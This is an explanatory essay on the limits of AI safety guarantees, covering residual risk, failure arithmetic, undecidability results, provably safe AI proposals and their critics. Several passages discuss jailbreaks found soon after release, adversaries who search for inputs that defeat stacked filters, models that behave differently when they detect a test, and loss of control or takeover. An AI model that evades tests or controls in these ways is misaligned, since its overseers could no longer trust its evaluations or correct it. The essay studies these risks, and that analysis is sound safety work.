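# Why guarantees of AI safety are hard to make, and how the remaining risk is stated

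## What a safety guarantee would have to say

A safety guarantee for an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a claim that, given stated assumptions, a stated harm will not happen or will happen with no more than a stated probability. Most of what developers, researchers and governments do about the dangers of AI is risk reduction, which lowers the probability or severity of a harm without ruling it out. Prevention is much stronger, because it means the harm does not happen even once in a given period and setting. Public statements often fail to distinguish the two, and a company that has made an attack harder can sound as if it has made the attack impossible.

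Large expert reviews do not expect every failure to be prevented. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, says that risk management measures "will likely fail to prevent some AI-related incidents". In response to a year of growing misuse and malfunction, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) gives societal resilience, meaning preparation for failures that are not prevented, its own chapter alongside those on preventing failures.

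### The basic terms

Misuse is a person deliberately using an AI system to do serious harm, as when a fraudster has a chatbot write letters in a bank's name and empties the accounts of people who believe them. A malfunction is a system's failure at its task that causes harm nobody intended, as when a chatbot gives a parent the wrong dose for a child's fever medicine. Loss of control means that AI systems act against their overseers' intentions in ways the overseers cannot stop or correct. A small example would be an email assistant that keeps deleting messages after its owner orders it to stop, and that the owner cannot switch off. The extreme case is takeover, in which AI systems would gain the power to decide what happens to people.

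A safeguard is any measure meant to stop or limit harm, such as a filter, a monitor or an access rule. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all safeguards are in place. A seat belt is a safeguard, and the chance that a driver wearing one still dies in a crash is residual risk.

Product standards already distinguish "safe" from "free of risk". ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies, defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity, and safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. According to the guide, every product has some residual risk, including products that are safe by this definition. The guide recommends the name "protective helmet" over "safety helmet" because the public tends to hear "safe" as an assurance that nothing can go wrong. The definition doesn't settle how much risk is tolerable, which is largely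 a question for politics and law.

The US standards agency NIST takes the same position on AI. Its *Framing Risk* (2023) warns that trying to eliminate risk entirely can backfire, because some failures cannot be eliminated and the attempt wastes resources needed for more serious risks. NIST wants providers to document the residual risk instead, which forces them to think through what they are releasing and lets users know what risk they are taking on.

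### The parts of a guarantee

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) quotes "no single failure shall cause loss of life" as a typical safety goal, and lists what risk managers have to specify before they set one: the system's purpose and boundaries, the environment it operates in, its likely users, and the criteria for acceptable risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* has a similar list for reporting safety test results, including the system's version, the test environment, what counted as success, and the assumptions that connect behaviour in the test to risk in the world.

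Six parts are enough for a guarantee: the harm, the system, how people reach it, the period, a limit on the probability, and the assumptions. Suppose a company makes this invented claim: "From 1 January to 31 December, the probability that anyone obtains working instructions for a mass-casualty weapon from version 4 of our model, through our own website, is at most 1 in 1,000, provided that nobody steals the model and that no more than 10,000 people seriously try." Each part limits the claim, and leaving any of them out would make the claim sound stronger than the company's evidence supports.

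| Part | In the full claim | What a listener may assume if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Working instructions for a mass-casualty weapon | The claim covers all harm, including fraud and hacking |
| System | Version 4 of the model | It covers the next version too, or this one with new tools attached |
| Setting | The company's own website | It covers products that other firms build on the model |
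| Period | One year | It holds for good |
| Probability | At most 1 in 1,000 | The probability is zero |
| Assumptions | No theft, no more than 10,000 serious attempts | It holds whatever happens |

The period a guarantee covers is easy to overlook because a yearly risk looks small. A harm with a 1% chance of happening each year, independently of other years, has about a 26% chance of happening at least once in thirty years.

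A safety claim becomes misleading if nobody withdraws it after its assumptions stop being true. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a driverless car that covers a million miles without its test driver having to step in. This seems to show that the car fails less than once in a million miles, but it assumes that other drivers will keep behaving as they did during the test. If they get used to such cars and begin to drive more aggressively around them, the test no longer represents the conditions on the road, even though the car hasn't changed.

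### Absolute, probabilistic and conditional guarantees

An absolute guarantee is a claim that the harm will not happen, while a probabilistic guarantee sets an upper limit on its probability. Either kind is conditional if it holds only under certain assumptions. In practice, any guarantee about a machine in the physical world is conditional.

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to supply guarantees of this kind, and they accept several forms. The most demanding is a mathematical proof that the system will follow a written safety rule for every possible input. This looks like an absolute guarantee, but the proof depends on a "world model", a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. If that description is wrong, the proof doesn't show that the system will follow the rule in its actual surroundings. They also accept a reliable upper limit on the probability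 that the system breaks the rule. Where neither is available, they would accept an estimate of such a limit that becomes more accurate with more computing power.

A reader judging a safety guarantee should usually look at its conditions before its stated probability, because the conditions can matter more. Suppose a proof shows that the probability of a harm is one in a million if certain assumptions hold, and there is a 1% chance that they don't. If nothing is known about what happens when they fail, the best overall guarantee anyone can give is that the probability of harm is no more than about 1%. That is ten thousand times the stated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the assumptions fail.

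### A thousandfold reduction that prevents nothing

Suppose a safeguard stops 99.9% of serious attempts at some misuse, all of which would otherwise succeed. One attempt in a thousand still gets through, so the safeguard has cut the number of successes a thousandfold.

Whether it prevents the misuse depends on how many people try. Write p for the chance that a single attempt succeeds, here 0.001, and n for the number of attempts. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent of one another, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n, that is, 1 − p multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one success is whatever is left:

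1 − (1 − p)^n

The average number of successes is simpler, just n times p.

| Serious attempts | Average successes without the safeguard | Average successes with it | Chance of at least one success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.1 | about 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | about 63% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10 | about 99.995% |

A safeguard that lets through one attempt in 1,000 will stop about 9,990 of 10,000 attempts, but at least one success is still almost certain. To bring the chance of any success down to 1% over the same 10,000 attempts, the safeguard would have to let through only about one attempt in a million, which is a thousandfold improvement.

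Getting past a safeguard does not by itself cause a catastrophe. Someone who extracts dangerous instructions still has to carry them out, and most people would fail. The formula accounts for this if p is the probability of the harm itself. If one in a hundred of those who get through goes on to do the damage, p falls from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000, and 10,000 attempts carry a risk of about 9.5% instead of near-certainty. A guarantee therefore has to name the harm, because someone is much more likely to get the instructions than to build the weapon.

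The numbers of attempts in the table are small compared with the traffic of a popular AI system. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out that people query language models billions of times a day, so even rare failures will occur. A language model picks its words partly by chance, so it can answer the same request differently each time. The researchers gave five small models 313 harmful requests, without using any trick to get around the models' safety training. One of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each of them once. After 10,000 answers to each request, it had given at least one harmful response to 74.0% of them. An automated judge decided which responses were harmful, so the exact percentages should be read with some caution, but errors by the judge could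 not account for such a large difference.

### When to count the average and when to count the first

For repairable harms that recur, the average is the right measure. A bank that loses money to card fraud refunds the customer, fixes the weakness that allowed the fraud, and budgets for the yearly total. If a safeguard cuts ten thousand frauds to ten, it has succeeded even though ten remain, because the bank avoids nearly all of the losses.

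For irreversible harms, the right measure is the chance of at least one such event, rather than an average over many years. An engineered pandemic or an AI takeover would not be followed by 9,999 good years that made up for the bad one, and a second such event would add little harm if the world had not survived the first. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this measure in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* for the risk of putting a model into wide use, and consider it especially important where a single failure can be catastrophic.

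Reducing risk is still worthwhile when the harm is irreversible. If only 100 people ever make a serious attempt, the safeguard in the table probably prevents a disaster that would otherwise be certain. But n, the number of people who make an attempt, is often the least known quantity. A developer can measure how often its filter fails in a test, but it cannot count the people who will want to defeat the filter next year.

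### An adversary who chooses where to try

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of failure and that the attempts are independent. The first assumption is easy to drop. Jones and colleagues give each request its own probability of failure, so the risk of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). They found that much of the risk often comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities. This matters little when failures are random, because those requests turn up only by chance, but it matters more when someone who wants to cause harm searches for them.

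If a building has 1,000 doors and one is unlocked, an inspector who tries doors at random will correctly find that the building stops 99.9% of attempts. A burglar who also picks doors at random, and forgets which ones he has tried, has a 63% chance of getting in within 1,000 tries. A burglar who tries the doors in order is certain to get in by the thousandth try, and takes about 500 on average. If he then tells his friends which door is unlocked, they will all get in on their first try. The inspector's figure is therefore useless for forecasting burglaries, even though it describes the doors correctly.

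This is the main reason Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that testing can establish safety against people trying to break a system. They argue that there is always a risk that an adversary is better at finding dangerous inputs than the testers were. They cite OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, which went through months of detailed evaluation, yet users got around its precautions within a day of its release. Jones and colleagues limit their misuse forecasts to adversaries who do not adapt, so the forecasts don't cover the people a developer has most reason to fear.

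An adversary who can choose how to attack also makes it harder to calculate how much a backup safeguard helps. If two safeguards each let through one attempt in a thousand, and their failures are independent, only one attempt in a million gets past both. Independence can be a reasonable assumption for machine parts that wear out separately, but it is a poor one when somebody is searching for an approach that defeats both safeguards at once. If such an approach exists, the second safeguard adds no protection against the person who finds it.

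Defenders can also respond while they still run the system. A company that bans an account after several failed attempts lowers n, and one that repairs a weakness as soon as somebody reports it lowers p for later attempts. But a repair made after the first successful attempt is too late to prevent an irreversible harm.

In a loss-of-control scenario, the adversary might be the AI system itself. Some models can already detect when they are being tested and behave differently when they do, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. If a model avoids failing when it detects a test, its failures are not random, and a low failure rate in testing is weak evidence about its behaviour in use.

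### Ten cases

The next ten cases each involve something that was proved, proposed, promised, legislated or reported about AI safety. Each account covers exactly what was claimed, what the claim rested on, and what became of it. The first two cases are mathematical proofs that no general test for safe behaviour can exist, and the proposal to prove AI systems safe anyway. The next four are the statistics of tests that find no failures; the filters that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses to try to keep its systems from helping with biological weapons; OpenAI's release of gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and alter; and test environments that were supposed to be sealed off from the outside world. The last four are company rules that promised to stop development under certain conditions; laws that require assurance, care or acceptable risk; a proposed ban on building superintelligence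 (AI far beyond human ability); and Anthropic's reports on the catastrophic risk from its own models, together with outside reviews of those reports.

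## The proofs that no general test for safe behaviour exists

The most useful safety guarantee would come from a universal checker, a program that could read any AI system's code and correctly determine, before the system runs, whether it will ever do harm. Theorems from the 1930s and 1950s imply that no such checker can exist, which is one of the few proven results in AI safety. They don't rule out showing that a particular AI system is safe, though people sometimes think they do.

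### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever, and it can be very hard to tell which a program will do. For example, a program could go through the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that there is no such number. Nobody has proved it, and Pérez-Acle (2026) notes in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* that there is no known exception below 4 × 10^18, so nobody knows whether this program would ever stop.

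In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no single program can answer this question correctly for all programs. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose somebody has written a program H that takes the text of any program, together with any input, and always reports correctly whether that program would halt on that input. Then anyone could use H to write another program, G:

1. G takes the text of a program as its input.
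2. G uses H to find out whether that program would halt when given its own text.
3. If H reports "halts", G goes into an endless loop. If H reports "runs forever", G stops.

Suppose a program H could always tell whether a given program halts on a given input. We could then write a program G that takes a program's text, uses H to check whether that program halts when given its own text, and does the opposite of what H reports. When G is given its own text, it runs forever if H reports that it halts, and halts if H reports that it runs forever. H is wrong either way, so it cannot exist. The proof assumes nothing about how H works, so faster computers or cleverer methods won't help.

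Half of the problem is easy, though, because running a program until it stops proves that it stops. But if it runs for a year without stopping, that doesn't show whether it will stop the year after. Pérez-Acle compares this to a smoke alarm that is conclusive only when it rings. The same is true of a rule such as "never perform the forbidden action". Watching a program will eventually expose any violation, but no amount of watching can prove that the program will never break the rule.

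### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to nearly every question about what programs do. He proved that if some programs have a certain behavioural property and others lack it, no checker can decide correctly for every program whether it has that property. For example, no checker can tell for every program whether it ever prints the letter X. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it is more than 100 lines long, which a checker can decide by counting the lines.

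The proof shows that if a checker could always tell whether a program will print X, it could also be used to solve the halting problem, which Turing showed to be impossible in general. Given any program P, one can write a new program that runs P with its output hidden and then prints X. The new program prints X exactly when P halts, so checking the new program would settle whether P halts.

The method works for other properties too. We start with a program that runs forever and does nothing, and choose a second program so that only one of the two has the property. We then run the second program after P instead of printing X. The checker's answer for the combination again shows whether P halts.

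### A checker for harm

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied this reasoning to AI. They imagined a procedure, Harm(R, D), that returns "true" if running the AI's program R on input D would harm humans, and "false" otherwise. The input could be as complex as the state of the world. A second procedure, Control, blocks the program if Harm returns "true" and lets it run if not.

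Harm is a hypothetical procedure that always correctly predicts whether a program will harm people. The proof that it cannot exist uses a program called HaltHarm, which takes any program T and an input I, runs T on I in isolation, and then runs HarmHumans(), a routine that harms people. HaltHarm therefore does harm if and only if T halts on I. If Harm existed, it could be used to predict whether any program halts on a given input, which Turing proved no procedure can do.

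This is Rice's theorem with "harms humans" as the property. To apply it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assumed that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any program and must be capable of at least one harmful act. They thought this was unavoidable if people want such machines to help with problems like epidemics, poverty and climate change. A procedure that could always tell whether such a machine will do harm would then also have to be right about every program the machine might simulate.

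The paper proves that no procedure can perfectly separate harmful programs from harmless ones. Its title suggests a stronger result because it uses "contained" in a special sense. The paper defines a machine as containable if a control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. A computer locked in a vault with its power cut off is harmless but not contained in this sense, because it can't take harmless actions either.

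They also concluded that any practical method will have some rate of error, however small. That is true, but the errors can all be refusals of safe programs. A checker that refuses every program it cannot prove safe will make many errors of this kind and never approve an unsafe program.

### Particular programs and restricted programs

A month after publication, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge pointed out in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers study particular ones. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. CSER also rejected the added assumption, because developers could in principle build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs as part of its work.

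The point about particular programs is correct and rules out the most sweeping readings of the theorem. The suggestion about design is harder to put into practice now than it was in 2021, because AI agents routinely write and run code. Pérez-Acle's paper is about this situation, in which an AI assistant submits programs and a gatekeeper must decide whether each may run.

A small invented example shows how restricting a program can make its safety decidable. A lift controller remembers only whether the lift is moving and whether the door is open. It has two buttons, "open" and "go", and the safety rule is that the lift must never move with its door open. The controller works as follows:

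| Current situation | No button | "Open" | "Go" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still, door closed | No change | Still, door open | Moving, door closed |
| Still, door open | No change | No change | Still, door closed |
| Moving, door closed | No change | Still, door closed | No change |

If the lift starts stationary with its door closed, it can only ever be in one of the three situations on the left of the table, because every entry leads to one of them, and none of the three breaks the rule. Nine checks are therefore enough to prove that the controller will never send the lift off with its door open, however long it runs and in whatever order people press the buttons. A faulty controller that set the lift moving when someone pressed "go" with the door open would fail one of these checks.

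The method works because the controller has so little memory. Each extra yes-or-no fact it stores doubles the number of possible situations, and 300 such facts give more situations than there are atoms in the observable universe. A clever proof can often cover many situations at once, but Pérez-Acle shows that for programs with m bits of memory, any checker that is always right needs on the order of 2^m steps for at least one program.

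### Refusing whatever cannot be proved safe

A gatekeeper can also consider any program and reject those it cannot prove safe. Some operating systems do this with the verifier in eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the operating system's core.

A gatekeeper that never approves an unsafe program also rejects some safe ones, and Pérez-Acle shows how to construct such a safe program for any gatekeeper of this kind. The program searches for a proof of its own safety that the gatekeeper would accept, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. No such proof can exist, because the gatekeeper would then have approved an unsafe program. The search therefore never succeeds, so the program never does anything forbidden, but the gatekeeper cannot approve it.

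A crude test also rejects some ordinary safe programs. Pérez-Acle examined every possible machine of a very simple type, using a test that passed a machine only if the forbidden action appeared nowhere in it. The test passed 71.9% of the safe machines with three internal states, but only 47.3% of those with five.

Questions about what a program does within a time limit are decidable, because a checker can run the program in isolation for the whole period and see what happens. But no checker can always be right and also be much faster than that. A program can run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicted, so any early verdict on that program is wrong. Pérez-Acle tried this on eight checkers, including one that ran each program for half the permitted time, and only the one that used the full time was right.

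Ball, Goldwasser and colleagues (2025) showed, under standard assumptions in cryptography, that for some language models no filter that uses much less computing power than the model can catch every harmful request. This matters for the filters that companies put around AI models, because those filters have to be fast.

These results describe the worst case. When Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of at most 24 instructions, about 1.6% of those he could classify were unsafe, and watching each program for 128 steps exposed all of the unsafe ones. He acknowledges that such short random programs are a poor guide to AI systems, but his findings do suggest that the theoretical limit matters mainly when somebody writes a program to defeat the checker.

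### Building machines that halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that no checker can work for every possible AI system. They want developers to build systems from components already proved safe, and to make sure every system reaches a final state after a finite number of steps.

A standard neural network always halts, because it performs a fixed number of calculations on each input. There are 2^L possible inputs of length L bits, and a checker could in principle run the network on all of them and pass each output to a "judge", a program that decides whether an output is acceptable. The network's safety is therefore decidable, but the check would never finish in practice, because even a 40-character message, at eight bits per character, has about 10^96 possible versions.

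Their less demanding alternative is to run the judge whenever the system is in use and replace any output it rejects with a harmless one. The combined system can never produce an output that the judge rejects, but it runs more slowly and is less useful whenever the replacement is a poor answer.

The main difficulty, as the paper acknowledges, is writing the judge. For a program that rates the probability that a photograph shows a cat, the judge might only have to check that the number is between 0 and 1. A judge for a chatbot would have to recognise harmful advice in every form. If it approved a harmful answer, the user would receive that answer without any breach of the mathematical guarantee, which covers only what the judge rejects.

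Halting is harder to ensure for agents. An agent runs a model repeatedly and acts on the results, so it can go on indefinitely even if every run of the model ends. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, a 2024 preprint by Melo, Máximo and colleagues, suggests a counter that forces the whole system into a final state, or a penalty for running too long that outweighs any possible reward. Melo and colleagues accept that the penalty would limit what the system can do over time. A company that wanted an agent to look after its servers for years would have to keep restarting it, and a proof about one run of the agent wouldn't cover the whole series if the agent could leave files for the next run.

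A machine that halts can still do harm before it stops. The HarmHumans() routine in Alfonseca and colleagues' proof finishes in finite time, so a program that runs it and then ends would meet the halting requirement. Melo and colleagues claim only that halting makes it decidable whether a system is safe, and the answer may be that it is unsafe.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

In the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that using machines that always halt does not solve the problem for an AI that changes its own code. He grants that the safety of one fixed, finite system is decidable, though checking it may take an impossible amount of computation. But an AI becomes a different system each time it rewrites itself, and he argues that a guarantee would have to cover every finite system it might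 become. A theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 rules out a general procedure for this.

He then applies Rice's theorem to whether rewriting a system changes its safety status. If a rewriting method makes at least some safe systems unsafe, then under mild technical conditions no algorithm can decide in every case whether the next rewrite will change that status. He thinks adding an AI supervisor doesn't help, because a supervisor able to check a general AI would have to be a general AI itself and would need checking too.

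Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety. This claim is stronger than his theorem supports. If the lift controller rewrote itself every night to serve one more floor but never changed the rules about the door, the same nine checks would cover every version, even though its behaviour never stopped changing.

He could answer that such a controller is not a general AI, because he defines general AI as able to modify itself without restriction. Alfonseca and colleagues' conclusion depends on a similar assumption, that a superintelligence must be able to run any program. Whether a very capable AI needs either ability is an open engineering question that computability theory cannot settle.

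### Yampolskiy's perpetual safety machine

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has made the best-known argument that permanent control of advanced AI is impossible. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he considers what he regards as the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He concludes that people can make AI safer but never completely safe, and that anything less than complete safety is inadequate when human survival is at stake. He accepts that people can verify and fully control simple systems, such as a fixed program for playing tic-tac-toe.

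In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*), Roman Yampolskiy compared controlling superintelligence to building a "perpetual safety machine", which he considers as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break the argument in the interview into premises. The table below gives the main premises, with an assessment of each.

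| Premise | What kind of claim it is |
|---|---|
| Perpetual motion is impossible, and permanent control of AI is like it | A law of physics joined to an analogy |
| AI systems will keep improving, modify themselves and meet people with bad intentions | A forecast |
| There is no second chance after an existential catastrophe | True by definition if everyone is dead, but that an AI failure would be so severe is a forecast |
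| Permanent safety requires the most complex software ever made to have no bugs for a century or more | An engineering claim, and too strong, because only bugs that could lead to the catastrophe matter |
| Nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely | A generalisation from experience |
| Formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification) never gives complete certainty, especially for systems that modify themselves | A theorem if it means one method for all programs, but not if it means a proof about one program as modelled |
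| A system that modifies itself can store some of its code elsewhere | Depends on what its developers let it reach |

Only the argument's premise about verification rests on a theorem, and that theorem doesn't support the premise in the form the argument needs. The comparison with perpetual motion is also weaker than it sounds, because the laws of thermodynamics rule out every perpetual motion machine, but no known law of computation implies that every safe system must eventually become unsafe. Yampolskiy's 2022 paper quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on the difference between calling something "impossible" because a proof rules it out and calling it that because the speaker can see no way to do it. The evidence so far supports calling permanent control of AI impossible only in the second, weaker sense.

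Yampolskiy's conclusion could still be true. In *Our Guest Roman Yampolskiy Discusses*, an interview with the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group, he gave a shorter argument that superintelligence is probably coming soon and nobody knows how to control it. This version barely depends on mathematics, and anyone who accepts both claims has good reason to worry even without an impossibility proof.

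The word "perpetual" also matters, because even a small yearly risk of a catastrophic loss of control makes one almost certain eventually if the risk never falls. But if the yearly risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the chance of one ever happening stays below 2%. So perpetual safety is possible in principle even if no year is free of risk, as long as the risk falls fast enough.

Yampolskiy expects the opposite. He thinks defenders can keep up for a while, but that the gap between human and machine intelligence will eventually become too large, so he says people should not build general superintelligence at all. The AI researcher Yann LeCun argued on the same podcast that every technological breakthrough has produced countermeasures, and that AI will be no exception. According to Koçak and colleagues, the two men agree about what AI can do now and that human extinction would be unacceptable,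 but disagree about matters such as how fast AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from its failures.

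## The proposal to prove AI systems safe

No program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it is safe, but a checker can reject any program that comes without a proof of safety. Some researchers want to apply this approach to powerful AI. An AI system would have to supply a mathematical proof that its program or action meets a written safety rule, and a small, simple checker would confirm the proof before the system could run the program or take the action.

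*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) makes the boldest case for proving AI systems safe, calling it the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task. It argues that however capable an AI system becomes, it cannot prove a false theorem or do something that is provably impossible. Checking a proof is also much easier than finding one, so people could accept a proof from an AI system they distrust, as long as they trust the checker. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark mentioned a proof checker of only 350 lines of code, and proposed outlawing AGI that has no quantitative safety bounds.

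Tegmark and Omohundro also want to build such checks into machines. In one of their examples, terrorists use AI to design a virus, have a laboratory make its DNA, and spread it with drones. With the checks in place, computer chips would not run a program without a proof of safety, the DNA synthesiser would not make the sequence, and the drones would not fly. The two researchers would first protect nuclear weapons and laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, and then AI chips and the factories that make them. Every maker of powerful hardware would have to take part, because a chip without the check would run any program.

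Dalrymple and colleagues argue more modestly for proofs as one part of a portfolio that also includes testing. They compare AI with bridges. About 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Some bridges still collapse, so the comparison supports expecting a large reduction in risk, but not its elimination.

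### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues combine the world model, their mathematical description of the AI system's surroundings, with a specification of which effects are acceptable and a verifier. The verifier produces evidence, ideally a proof, that the system meets the specification in the world the model describes.

Suppose an AI system runs the pump that fills a town's water tank. Once a minute, a sensor reads the water level and the system decides whether to run the pump for the next minute. It has learned to save electricity, and nobody understands how it decides.

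In the world model for this task, the pump adds 4 cm of water per minute when it is on and nothing when it is off, while the town uses between 0 and 3 cm per minute. The model allows for any amount in that range instead of predicting how much the town will use. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this approach for human behaviour because nobody can write a model of people that is both precise and understandable.

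The specification is that every reading must lie between 100 cm, which leaves a reserve for the fire brigade, and 500 cm, where the tank overflows.

The verifier works out which decisions are safe. With the pump on, the level rises by between 1 and 4 cm, so "on" is safe at any level up to 496 cm. With the pump off, the level falls by at most 3 cm, so "off" is safe at 103 cm or above. At least one of the two decisions is safe at every level from 100 to 500 cm, so a gatekeeper that lets safe decisions through and reverses unsafe ones will keep the tank within those limits, as long as it starts within them and the model is right. The proof doesn't depend on how the AI system works, so it would still hold if somebody replaced the system with a hostile one.

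If a water main bursts and drains 10 cm a minute, or the sensor sticks at 300 cm, the model is wrong and the proof no longer applies. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for this. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε in each step, a plan that is provably safe for n steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n

Suppose ε is one in a million per minute. The guarantee is then about 99.86% for a single day, but only about 59% for a year, which has 525,600 minutes. The true probability may be much higher, because a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm, but the proof can't show that it is.

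Dalrymple and colleagues suggest two remedies. A monitor can compare the readings with the model and hand control to a simple backup system when the two don't match. The operator can also limit the guarantee to a short period and require a new proof before the system may continue.

The tank is an easy case. Dalrymple and colleagues grade specifications from level 0 (no specification) to level 7 (one that would encode everything people might want in every context). A hand-written rule about a limited property, like the one for the tank, is at level 3. They also warn that a simplified stand-in for "harm" can fail once a capable system starts to optimise against it, so more capable systems need more accurate specifications.

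### What the proofs about seL4 cover

Proofs about ordinary software show what a proof can guarantee in practice. The best-known example is the proof of seL4, a microkernel, which is the innermost part of an operating system and controls what every other program may do. The seL4 project has proved that about 10,000 lines of the kernel's code do exactly what a written specification describes. For some versions, it has also proved that the kernel stops programs from changing or reading each other's data without permission.

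seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions on which these proofs depend. The table below gives the main ones, along with the results.

| Subject | Status |
|---|---|
| The main code behaves exactly as the specification describes | Proved |
| Programs cannot change or read each other's data without permission | Proved for some versions, if the system's designer sets the permissions correctly |
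| About 340 lines of low-level code on ARM processors | Assumed correct |
| About 1,200 lines that start the kernel | Assumed correct |
| The processor and memory | Assumed to work as specified, with nobody tampering with them |
| Devices that can write directly to memory | Assumed absent or well behaved |
| Secrets that leak through the timing of operations | Not covered |

The project reports that nobody has found a functional error in the verified code since it completed the main proof in 2009. Over the same period, developers have found small defects in every type of unverified code in the kernel, including the start-up code. This is strong evidence that proofs remove the errors they cover. The evidence comes from the project itself, but a separate group had a similar result with CompCert, a program that translates code for the processor and was also proved correct. The group spent about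 six years of processor time trying to make CompCert produce wrong code, and found none of the middle-stage errors it had found in every other such program it tested.

The seL4 project says there are "no absolute guarantees about the physical world". A faulty chip or a cosmic ray that changes memory can make its kernel misbehave even if the proof is correct.

A proof about permissions also doesn't show that whoever holds the permissions will use them well. The kernel can stop an AI agent from reading another program's passwords. But if the agent has permission to send emails, the kernel will let it send a fraudulent one.

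### Dickson's objections

Andrew Dickson, one of the proposal's most detailed critics, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and that nobody has such a proof for any physical machine. For example, engineers proved that certain internal bugs would not make the Perseverance Mars lander's software fail, but they had no proof that the lander would reach the ground safely.

Nora Ammann, a contributing author of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, replied that a model can be accurate without being exact. The tank model, for example, is correct as long as the town uses between 0 and 3 cm a minute. A model that allows for a range also needs less data, which partly answers Dickson's objection that nobody could measure the starting conditions in enough detail.

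Dalrymple and colleagues add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write such models, but it doesn't make the assumptions true. They also argue that an AI system that could reliably carry out complicated plans would have to predict the world well, so if AI is dangerous enough to worry about, good world models must be possible. That doesn't quite follow, because an attacker only has to predict that one plan will work, while a verifier has to cover every way an action could cause harm.

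Dickson's main example is DNA synthesis. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an AI system that would verify, for any DNA sequence, that the risk of harmful use stays below a conservative limit. According to Dickson, precisely predicting a new virus's effects on a person would require physically simulating the whole body over several years. The leading simulation he cites covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

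Omohundro replied that in his and Tegmark's proposal, a biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the proof would show only that the synthesiser cannot make anything else. The machine would not have to work out which sequences are safe. That makes the proof far more achievable, because a computer can compare a sequence with a list without modelling any biology. But the proof would not protect against a mistake by the board. This guarantee is also narrower than some claims in the 2023 paper, which describes AI design tools that would reject any design not provably safe for humans.

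Ammann's answer is to simplify the biological prediction. She would compare every protein that a virus can make with every protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the DNA sequence unless the model rules out entry into a cell. This would also block some useful gene therapies, and she accepts that it is too hard for current technology. The test covers only viruses that enter cells, so it would miss DNA sequences that are dangerous because they code for toxins.

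Dickson also doubts that anyone can specify harms such as misinformation. A genuine photograph can mislead people if somebody presents it out of context, and a chatbot's developer can't know where a user will post an answer. Ammann largely agrees and doesn't think the approach is promising for building safe chatbots.

Dickson's last objection is that it is hard to know whether a proof applies to a particular machine. A buyer may be able to check that a proof about a DNA synthesiser is valid, but still not know whether the machine on the bench matches the design in the proof. A user of an online chatbot has even less evidence of a match. Ammann suggests cryptographic methods and tamper-resistant hardware, which could help but would need guarantees of their own.

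### Hatfield-Dodds's objections

Zac Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their paper and was offered co-authorship, but he doesn't believe its core claims. He complains that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when they argue that proofs are feasible, and about current or near-future AI in general when they argue that proofs are necessary.

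Ammann's reply partly confirms this gap. She thinks the approach suits electricity grids, supply chains and other areas that scientists understand well, but is less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do. She expects the greatest early benefit to come from securing critical infrastructure, because this would limit the damage that criminals or AI systems could do. Many narrow applications could also add up to broad protection, but that would not amount to a guarantee that a general AI system is safe.

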